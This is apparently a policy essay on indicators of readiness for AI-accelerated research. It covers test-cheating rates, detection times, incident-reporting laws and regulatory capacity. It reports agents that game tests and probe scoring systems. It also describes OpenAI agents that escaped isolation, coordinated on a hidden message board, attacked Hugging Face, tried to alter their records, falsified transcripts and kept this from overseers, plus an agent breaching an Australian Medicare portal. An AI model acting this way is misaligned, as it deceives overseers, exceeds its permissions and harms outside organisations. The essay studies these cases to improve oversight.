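|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

This measure does well on all three conditions for a readiness indicator. The scoring rule is fairly clear, and an outside company applies it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, which should make results easier to compare over time. The range is also wide enough to be useful, since a model that cheats in most runs is a poor choice for unsupervised safety research, whatever the exact figures.

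The rates are less informative about the models at the top of the table. Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so 4% could come from a model that cheats occasionally in all of them, or from one that cheats every time in a single scenario and never in the rest. The second model would be more predictable but more dangerous to anyone whose work resembled that scenario. A threshold should therefore cover the rate in the worst scenario as well as the average.

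Results from one test may not carry over to another. In September AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, for unauthorised attacks on software suppliers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it carried out such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. This result and the one from the storage-folder test can both be right. OpenAI may have improved the model before version 6.2, but AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and its simulated hacking tasks were quite unlike clearing out a storage folder.

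Instructions also affect how often models cheat. When Kouremetis warned models that cheating meant automatic failure and listed what they must not do, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system, which is arguably worse.

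The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely evaluators check for it. Kouremetis found cheating in 37.1% of passes, whereas an earlier study found it in 3.4% of successful attempts and the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of all attempts on a cybersecurity test. The denominators, models and tasks differed, but closer auditing probably explains a good part of the gap. NIST cautions that its figures show what its current tool detects and aren't a claim about how a model really behaves. Asking the model doesn't solve the problem, because in AISI's tests, models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time.

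If a scorer switches to a better detector, the rate may go up even if the model hasn't changed. The scorer should then also run the new detector on the old transcripts, so readers can see how much of the increase comes from the detector.

The number of incidents is the rate multiplied by the number of runs, so even a low rate can mean many incidents. If agents cheat in 0.8% of runs, a developer that runs 10,000 agents can expect about 80 to cheat. If acceleration leads the developer to run ten times as many, the rate has to fall to 0.08% to keep the number of incidents the same. A threshold should limit the expected number of incidents and, separately, how serious any one of them could be.

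### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The best-documented failure of 2026 happened during a test. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of several models, including one used only for internal research. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from each other. Some of them had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test would score them. They believed the scorer would read their transcripts, and they researched ways to alter the record. The agents often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment. According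 to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), a handful considered telling OpenAI, but none did.

The technical report that OpenAI published afterwards contains a detailed timeline.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 12–13 May | Agents begin leaving notes for each other in a shared software store |
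| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of the software store, and shut it down |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route |
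| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads staff to investigate unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts in June and early July, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also reports that the safeguards on its customer products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, but they weren't running in the research environment, where they matter most for an acceleration threshold.

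By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

### Problems missed by prior testing

Incidents like these offer a check on tests that doesn't depend on the tests themselves. If testing is mature, the problems that turn up in use should mostly be ones that the developer already knew about. A suitable indicator is

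missed share = serious incidents involving behaviour that no earlier test had revealed ÷ all serious incidents.

The calculation needs a dated list of the behaviours that testing has revealed. The developer has to write it before the incidents happen, because afterwards almost any incident will resemble something in an old test report. The entries also have to be specific, because an entry such as "may take unauthorised actions" would cover nearly everything on OpenAI's list.

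The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify even with a good list. Weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents use the message board and reach the internet, but they had not seen hundreds of agents work together to attack another company. A strict scorer would count the scale of the attack as missed and the message board as known but not acted on. The distinction is useful because a missed problem calls for better tests, whereas a known problem that nobody acted on calls for clearer authority to stop a run.

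With only a few serious incidents a year, the share that testing missed will fluctuate widely. If testing missed one of four incidents, the share is 25%, and a fifth incident that testing also missed would raise it to 40%. For some time, the descriptions of the incidents will be more informative than the percentage.

### Time to detection

Time to detection is the time from an agent's first unauthorised action until somebody who can stop it understands what is happening. In the Hugging Face case, the figure depends on which start and end points are used. It is 11 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to the alert on 19 July, or 12 days if measured to when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in. Measured to that same point from 26 May, the date of the first successful internet access that staff had evidence of, it is 55 days. A developer that chose the start and end points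 after an incident could pick whichever figure looked best.

Other incidents have been much quicker or slower to come to light. OpenAI's monitoring flagged one agent's unauthorised contact with an outside chatbot within 15 minutes, according to an OpenAI report that Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, links to. At the other extreme, Anthropic needed about seven months to notice the January incident that involved an early version of Opus 4.6. (Telling a government takes further time, and the length of that delay depends partly on the law.)

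How quickly a developer must detect and respond to a problem depends on how quickly the harm develops. In July the agents needed three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI would have had to notice them and intervene within that time to prevent the break-in, but it took 11 days. Agents can also organise quickly. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 50 had joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. A threshold could require a developer's usual detection time to be shorter than the fastest route to serious harm found in its own tests. This requirement would automatically become stricter as models get faster.

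The average time to detection is biased because it includes only the incidents that somebody has found. An incident from last month that will stay hidden for a year isn't in the figures yet, so recent months look better than they are. The average can also get worse when monitoring improves. If a developer installs a better monitor and searches its old logs, it may find several incidents that are a year old, which will raise its average. Grouping incidents by the date they happened, and revising the old figures as new cases emerge, makes both effects easier to see.

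All of this depends on accurate logs. Rein writes that current models are still relatively bad at hiding what they have done and leave plenty of evidence, but warns that developers should protect their logging systems as carefully as other critical security equipment. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications by the Hugging Face agents.

### Why more reported incidents can mean better detection

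The number of incidents that a developer reports is the product of three quantities:

reported incidents = incidents that happen × share detected × share published.

Suppose a developer has 200 incidents in one year, detects 10% of them and publishes half of those, which makes 10 reports. The following year it has 100 incidents, detects 50% of them and publishes 80% of those, which makes 40. Reports have quadrupled although incidents have halved.

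OpenAI's 19 published cases are therefore hard to interpret on their own. They could mean that its agents behave unusually badly, that its monitoring is unusually good, or that it is more willing to publish. A developer that has published nothing may have had no incidents, or it may not have looked. If a threshold counted reports against a developer, the easiest way to improve the score would be to stop looking. Wijk and colleagues similarly worried that a harsh report on their own investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They acknowledge that this concern affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

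Public reports from users have the same weakness. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 accounts of AI agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe. The site's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* describes the accounts as unverified reports. They are useful for finding kinds of misbehaviour that no test covers. But nobody knows how many agent runs they come from, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, and an increase in reports might only mean that more people are using agents.

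A developer can estimate what share of incidents it detects by staging harmless ones, similar to the sabotage tests that Chan and colleagues propose for oversight. If the people watching the monitors aren't warned and catch 30 of 40 staged incidents, the detection rate is about 75% for incidents of that kind. The result would be much more credible if an outside evaluator ran the exercise.

Comparing two monitors that work separately gives another estimate of how many incidents go undetected. Suppose one finds 30 real incidents, the other finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The first monitor caught 12 of the second one's 20, or 60%, so its 30 incidents are probably about 60% of a total of 50. Together the monitors found 38 different incidents, leaving about 12 that neither caught. This works only if the monitors miss incidents for unrelated reasons. An agent that knows how to hide from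 one may be able to hide from both, which would make the true total higher, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

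## Regulatory capacity as an indicator

Regulatory capacity is a government's ability to learn about a dangerous model or a serious incident, understand it and act in time. A developer can have good tests and fast detection and still not inform anyone outside the company. A scorer can count five components of regulatory capacity.

- **Legal powers in force:** what a public body can require of a developer today, leaving out bills and laws that haven't started.
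- **Technical staff and budget:** how many people can evaluate a model or question an incident report, and the money to keep them.
- **Access to unreleased models:** whether officials can test a model before the public gets it, and whether they have a right to or need an invitation.
- **Time from incident to official knowledge:** the days until somebody with authority to act understands what happened.
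- **Time from knowledge to action:** the days from then until a government step changes what the developer does.

The two times depend on how a regulator uses its powers, staff and access, and nobody can measure either time until something goes wrong.

### Powers and dates

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for six governments or agencies.

| Body | Powers over frontier developers | Deadline for incident reports | Next date |
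|---|---|---|---|
| California | Receives incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments; fines up to $1 million per violation | 15 days; 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously hurt | First yearly summary of incidents, 2027 |
| New York | A new office can write rules, but developers' duties haven't started | 72 hours | Law takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | None yet under its new law | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone may die or be seriously hurt | Law takes effect 1 January 2027; yearly outside audits from 1 January 2028 |
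| US federal government | No AI incident-reporting law; export controls and other general powers | None | Bills in Congress |
| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and model access, require fixes, impose fines and have a model withdrawn | "Without undue delay" | Models from before August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Founded as a research body without statutory powers; tests models by agreement | None | None set |

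The number of governments that require AI incident reporting is easy to compare over time. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU required it in July 2025. California's law, SB 53, took effect in 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois will bring the total to five in January.

A scorer should give no credit for a regulatory power before its start date. Otherwise a legislature could raise a country's readiness score overnight by passing a law that takes effect in 2030. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the law takes effect nine months later. The delay is longer in Illinois, where the governor signed the state's law on 7 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort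 to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the law's audits, which neither California nor New York requires, start almost 18 months after that.

Deadlines also need a starting point. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes the limit as 15 days from the incident, whereas McGuireWoods (2025) describes it as 15 days from discovery. Under the first reading, if an incident stayed hidden for two months, the report would be late before the developer knew about the incident. Illinois starts its 72-hour limit when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). This is fairer to developers, but the 72 hours may never start for a developer that doesn't look for incidents.

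The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against the most advanced models. It can fine a developer €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the office can also commission independent evaluations that include access to source code.

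The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as its first tool of choice, and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. This is a normal way to regulate, and it may get results sooner than litigation. But it makes the AI Office hard to score, because a regulator that settles every problem in private can leave the same public record as one that is afraid to use its powers.

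### Which incidents the laws cover

A 72-hour reporting deadline does little if the law's definition doesn't cover the incident. California, New York and Illinois use the same four-category definition of a "critical safety incident". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied it to July's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Nobody was hurt, so those three don't apply.

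The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must also happen outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents may have met the first condition, though it is debatable whether they deceived OpenAI or just used every means available. They probably met the second, because OpenAI was testing hacking skill and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The third is the hardest to meet, since the damage was limited and far from catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the incident arguably fell outside all three laws.

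They also object that the definition assumes a developer knows, before reporting an incident, whether it involved deception or increased the risk of catastrophe. A developer often can't tell without investigating, and the report is meant to start that investigation. Because the three state laws share this definition, an incident that goes unreported under California's law will also go unreported under New York's and Illinois's.

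The EU's reporting duty has a different gap. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property, and lawyers usually take "property" to mean physical objects. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that include serious cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines aren't binding on companies or courts, and it is less certain that the Act covers models a developer uses only internally. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

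A useful indicator here would be

coverage = known serious incidents that a developer clearly had to report ÷ all known serious incidents.

Lawyers could calculate this measure every year from a public list of incidents, and it would fall if agents started causing trouble in ways the legislature hadn't thought of. The word "clearly" matters because a developer's own lawyers will resolve the doubtful cases. The three state laws would score zero on this measure for Hugging Face, which a count of laws would not show.

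Even a covered incident may produce a report with little detail. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let the state's Office of Emergency Services demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office also receives summaries of developers' internal-use risk assessments, but developers choose which assessments to carry out, so they can reduce what the state learns by assessing less. In Illinois, the developer may redact the audit report before sending it to regulators (DLA Piper, 2026).

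This helps explain why Fischer and Presta (2026) could still write in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November that companies decide how, when and what to report.

Several governments are trying to change this. The California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) led to a search for amendments to SB 53. LawAI recommends replacing judgements about risk with observable events, such as a model circumventing its developer's controls or attacking another computer system, whether or not anyone suffers harm. In Congress, the FRONTIER bill would require reports within 72 hours, and three of its four triggers don't require harm, according to the LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Critics usually object that such broad duties create too much paperwork for developers and regulators. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers send a simple notice first and add details after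 dealing with the emergency, which seems a good answer for all but the worst incidents.

### Staff, money and access

Published staff totals rarely separate people with relevant technical experience from other employees. The Commission put the AI Office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, a figure that includes people who promote AI research and adoption. The UK government gave AISI's predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, £100 million in 2023, mostly to build a technical team. Comparing these figures gives little indication of which body could rigorously test a developer's safety argument. A better indicator is the number of staff who have evaluated a frontier model themselves or investigated a serious software failure.

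American states have assigned AI oversight to very different agencies. California and Illinois send incident reports to their emergency management offices, which mostly deal with disasters such as fires and floods. New York has put its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already regulates companies. Arnold and Llerena expect that states will often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions, and think they will need outside auditors to interpret the information they receive.

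How many staff a regulator needs depends on how many reports arrive. Suppose an office can examine ten reports a month and receives eight. If faster AI development doubles the number to 16, the backlog grows by six a month. After a year there are 72 unread reports, and a new one has to wait about seven months. The office has the same staff and budget, but it can no longer respond in time. Such volumes are realistic. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. A scorer should therefore publish the backlog next to the headcount.

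Law and practice differ most on access to unreleased models. The AI Office has a legal right to model access. AISI depends on developers' consent, yet it tested GPT-6 Astra with the usual safety filters switched off, which no ordinary customer can do. The US federal government falls between the two. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). California gets documents about internal models, but SB 53 gives it no specific power to examine the models themselves.

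It is useful to record both legal rights of access and tests carried out. AISI would score nothing for access if only legal rights counted, but might rank first if only tests did. Access by invitation can work very well for years and then stop when a developer has something to hide, and a legal right is of little use if no official has the skill to exercise it.

### Australia and the June breach

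On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials found out nine days later.

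| Delay | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI finds the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI tells the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The news reaches national officials | 10 to 19 September | 9 |
| Total | 19 June to 19 September | 92 |

(OpenAI may have found the breach a little before 12 August, in which case the first delay was shorter and the second longer.)

The breakdown lets us estimate how much time a reporting law would have saved. If Australia had had a 72-hour rule that clearly covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August, which would have cut the delay by 26 days. A 15-day rule would have cut it by 14. Either way, national officials would still have waited more than two months, because most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach. LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures would address that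 part of the delay, which a shorter reporting deadline can't reduce.

The government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours, until the agency's daily check of the inbox. The agency's round-the-clock security centre began work once the message reached it, and by 14 September staff were investigating and strengthening the system. An inspector who visited in May would have seen a well-equipped security operation and had no reason to ask about the inbox.

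Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) reached a similar view in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The review called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but it also found weaknesses in the government's own arrangements. The government's procedures for malicious cyber activity were well designed and tested, but they weren't designed for an AI agent that broke in while doing its research. Officials were unsure whether they were dealing with something new, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy.

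Time to action depends on which action is measured. The agency began fixing the portal within four days of the email, but changing what developers have to do is taking much longer. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties, with legislation expected in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In early December, twelve weeks after the email, a developer in the same position would still have had no new duty to report sooner. An acceleration threshold should use the slower figure, because fixing one website does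 not address the risks from the next model.

### Two models withdrawn without a licensing law

The United States is almost the opposite case. No federal law requires a licence to release an AI model, and the June executive order explicitly states that it does not create such a requirement. Yet on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice.

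In May, a count of AI laws would have rated the federal government close to zero for its ability to stop a model, but it stopped two a few weeks later. General powers clearly belong in the count. They have worked elsewhere too. California's attorney general opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and had served a subpoena by 2 October, about ten weeks after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack. Since every government has many old powers that might apply to AI, it seems sensible to credit only those that officials have used on an AI developer.

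It's less clear that the June order is evidence of readiness. It shows that the government can take a model off the market quickly, but not that it can pick the right model or knows when to let it back. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November. Unless the criteria are published, developers can't prepare to meet them and outsiders can't predict whether officials would act the same way next time.

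Governments also act forcefully against AI companies for reasons unrelated to safety readiness. In March, the Defense Department excluded Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to allow the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A commentary published by LawAI recounts that an appeals court upheld the decision and that Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. Whatever the merits of that dispute, it should not raise a country's score. An action should count only if the government has stated the danger it was responding to and what the developer must do to resolve it. Under that rule, the June withdrawal is only weak evidence of judgement, although it is good evidence of power.

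### How a readiness index did in a pandemic

Public health offers a much larger test of readiness scores than Australia and the Commerce Department, two cases that a defender of the scores could call exceptions. In October 2019, about two months before COVID-19 appeared, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, working with the Economist Intelligence Unit, published the *Global Health Security Index*. It scored 195 countries on their preparedness for epidemics, using 140 questions about topics such as laboratories, emergency plans and laws. The United States came first, with 83.5 points out of 100.

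By the end of 2021, the United States had recorded more than 800,000 deaths from the disease. New Zealand, which the index ranked 35th, had recorded about 50. Per person, the American death toll was roughly 250 times New Zealand's. The comparison is somewhat unfair because New Zealand is a remote island country and closed its borders, but an index of preparedness that ranked the United States higher deserves a closer look.

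Early studies found that the Global Health Security Index was a poor predictor of how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses among Organization for Economic Cooperation and Development countries*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) compared the scores of 36 mostly rich countries with their performance in the first months and found that the overall score did not predict it. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) covered more countries and tested the index alongside the Joint External Evaluation, a separate assessment that uses outside experts. Neither score helped much to predict how soon a country detected its first case or how many people died. Index scores had a positive correlation of about 0.3 with deaths per million, so higher-scoring countries tended to report slightly more deaths.

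The two scores had a correlation of 0.82. This agreement is a reason for caution about validating one governance score against another, because two groups of assessors can examine the same plans, laws and laboratories, reach the same conclusion, and both miss what determines the outcome.

The index had a plausible defence, though. Countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people. They also tend to count deaths better. Suppose two countries each lose 20,000 people. The well-prepared one records 95% of the deaths and reports 19,000, while the other records 25% and reports 5,000. Now suppose that, given the ages of their people, 30,000 deaths were expected in the first country and 10,000 in the second. The well-prepared country had about 0.7 times its expected deaths and the other had twice as many as expected, even though the reported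 figures made the well-prepared country look worse.

Later studies made adjustments of this kind. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse in COVID-19*, concluded that the apparent harm from being prepared was largely an artefact of misclassified deaths, older populations and earlier outbreaks. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure*, divided each country's excess deaths (those above the normal number for the period) by the number expected for its age structure. On this measure, countries with higher index scores had lower mortality, even after allowing for income.

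This partly supports the index. But the result of Ledesma and colleagues depended on which estimate of excess deaths they used, and it disappeared with the estimates from the World Health Organization and *The Economist*. Several of them also worked for organisations behind the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study in *The Lancet*, had already adjusted for age and other factors across 177 countries and territories and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. It did find that infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. Preparedness probably helped somewhat on average, but a country's total score seems to have been a poor guide to how it would do.

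### Why a single governance score would mislead

A governance score for AI has the same problem, because strict reporting duties, like good monitoring, raise the number of recorded incidents. Epidemiologists could correct for this because every country faced the same disease and most count deaths in some way. They had nearly 200 countries to compare and still disagree. AI governance has perhaps half a dozen relevant regulators and a handful of serious incidents, far too few to establish whether a score predicts anything, so readers would have to take its weights on trust.

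An average can also hide information that the assessors already had. The index that ranked the United States first overall ranked it 175th for access to healthcare, but only someone who read past the overall ranking could have guessed that many Americans would put off seeing a doctor.

It would be better to assess regulatory capacity by following one danger through the whole system. Suppose an unreleased model in California starts sabotaging safety research. Somebody has to report it, somebody has to understand the report, and somebody has to be able to make the developer stop. At present, California receives the reports, AISI has some of the most relevant expertise, and the AI Office and the US federal government have the strongest powers. Each could earn a respectable grade even if together they failed to stop the danger, because the links between them are weak. California may share incident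 reports with federal officials, but LawAI finds no authorisation for it to share the summaries of internal-use risk, where early signs of sabotage might appear. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with other countries if they first sign an agreement.

A threshold could list three or four dangers and record, for each, who would find out about it, who would judge the evidence, who could act, and how many days each step took last time. If no one is named for a step, governance isn't ready for that danger.

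Most of these steps have never happened, so the number of days they take will often have to be measured through drills. An outside organisation could send a regulator a realistic report of a fictional incident, with only the agency's head knowing it was a drill, and time how long the report takes to reach someone who can issue an order. The drill is cheap to repeat every six months, and the results are easy to compare as long as the reports are equally difficult. A drill would have revealed the problem with the inbox at Services Australia, but it can't reveal whether a minister would really shut down a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

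## Putting readiness and acceleration on one calendar

Security tests, safety case reviews and regulatory drills all produce dates or durations, as do forecasts of dangerous capabilities, so a scorer can put safeguards and capabilities on one calendar and calculate the readiness margin in months. The calculation needs four inputs: the time until the capability arrives at the old pace (D), the work left on the safeguard (W), and the speed-up in each (a for the capability, s for the safeguard). Of these, an outside evaluator has estimated only a, and only for one company.

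### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

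METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also covers only well-specified tasks, and METR doesn't know how closely progress on those tasks matches progress on messier real-world work.

The main public evidence on acceleration is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

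Other analyses of the benchmarks gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the figures for Anthropic's earlier models are too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the assumed start date of the faster trend. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, shows that moving this date changes the speed-up on the same index from 1.86 to 4.28. The analysis also converted the model's jump in score into a time horizon of 87 hours. METR later measured that horizon directly, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 55 hours. METR's tasks were too short to settle whether the 87-hour estimate was too high, but two months of data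 are clearly a poor basis for an acceleration factor.

Outsiders also can't test unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included Anthropic's recent internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models for their November update, so a scorer who relied on such tests might notice an acceleration late.

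The measured speedup also depends on which earlier pace is used as the baseline. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but METR's baseline is a period of 19 months. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four capability metrics, apparently due to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. If progress had already sped up partway through METR's baseline period, the average for that period is lower than the fastest rate within it. Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest extended rate without significant help from AI, so the factor relevant to the threshold could be lower than 1.9.

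METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress doubles in speed, a developer gains one extra year of progress per year, and on a simple reading AI supplies about 0.8 of that extra year. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

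Even people who follow AI acceleration closely had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had forecast 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

### Researcher speed and overall speed

Cotra shows that a twofold speed-up in progress is consistent with the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff have informally reported for their own work, because progress depends on more than researchers' labour.

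Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that better algorithms normally supply a share f of progress and that AI speeds up only this part. To double overall progress,

required speed-up in algorithmic progress = 1 + 1/f.

If algorithms supply half of normal progress, they have to improve three times as fast. If they supply two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough.

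To get from algorithms to labour, Cotra uses a simple Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula from economics:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate requires nine times the labour. Her final figure of about ten also allows for ideas getting harder to find. A tenfold speed-up here means each researcher does ten days of work in a day. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to coordinate.

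That allowance complicates using researcher speed to measure acceleration, because the speed-up in labour has to keep growing just to hold overall progress at double the old pace. A company could report that AI made its researchers six times as fast in the spring and ten times as fast in the autumn, even though its models were improving no faster in the autumn.

Researcher speed is also hard to measure. In July, METR (2026) published an attempt to infer it from how much code Anthropic produced, and one version of the model gave a speed-up of 2.33 to 2.66. But AI may write longer code to do the same job, or large amounts of low-stakes code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa, who posted a similar model on the forum LessWrong, notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

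For the readiness margin, a has to be the overall factor, because D is the time the capability would have taken at the old overall pace. A scorer who used Cotra's ten instead would conclude that a capability 12 months away was due in five weeks. The factor should also include acceleration that doesn't come from AI, because a dangerous capability still arrives early if a developer moves faster by hiring more people. AI's share matters for deciding whether a developer has met Anthropic's threshold, and for judging whether the acceleration is likely to cause further acceleration.

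The same mistake is easy to make on the safety side. If AI makes a safety team's labour nine times as fast, s is only three under Cotra's model, assuming safety research depends on experiments as much as capabilities research does. If the company also halves the team's computing power, s falls to about 2.1. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but the company dropped that check midway through the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny.

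### Anthropic's roadmap as a schedule

W and s have to come from developers' own plans. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the nearest thing to a public readiness schedule. Anthropic logs changes to the roadmap and archives old goals in their original wording, so outsiders can compare what it planned with what it reports having done.

| Goal | First target date | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
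| Choose and begin "moonshot" (unusually ambitious) security projects | 1 April 2026 | Done by 2 April |
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customer data | 1 April 2026 | Done 29 March; Anthropic decided in May not to set a follow-up goal |
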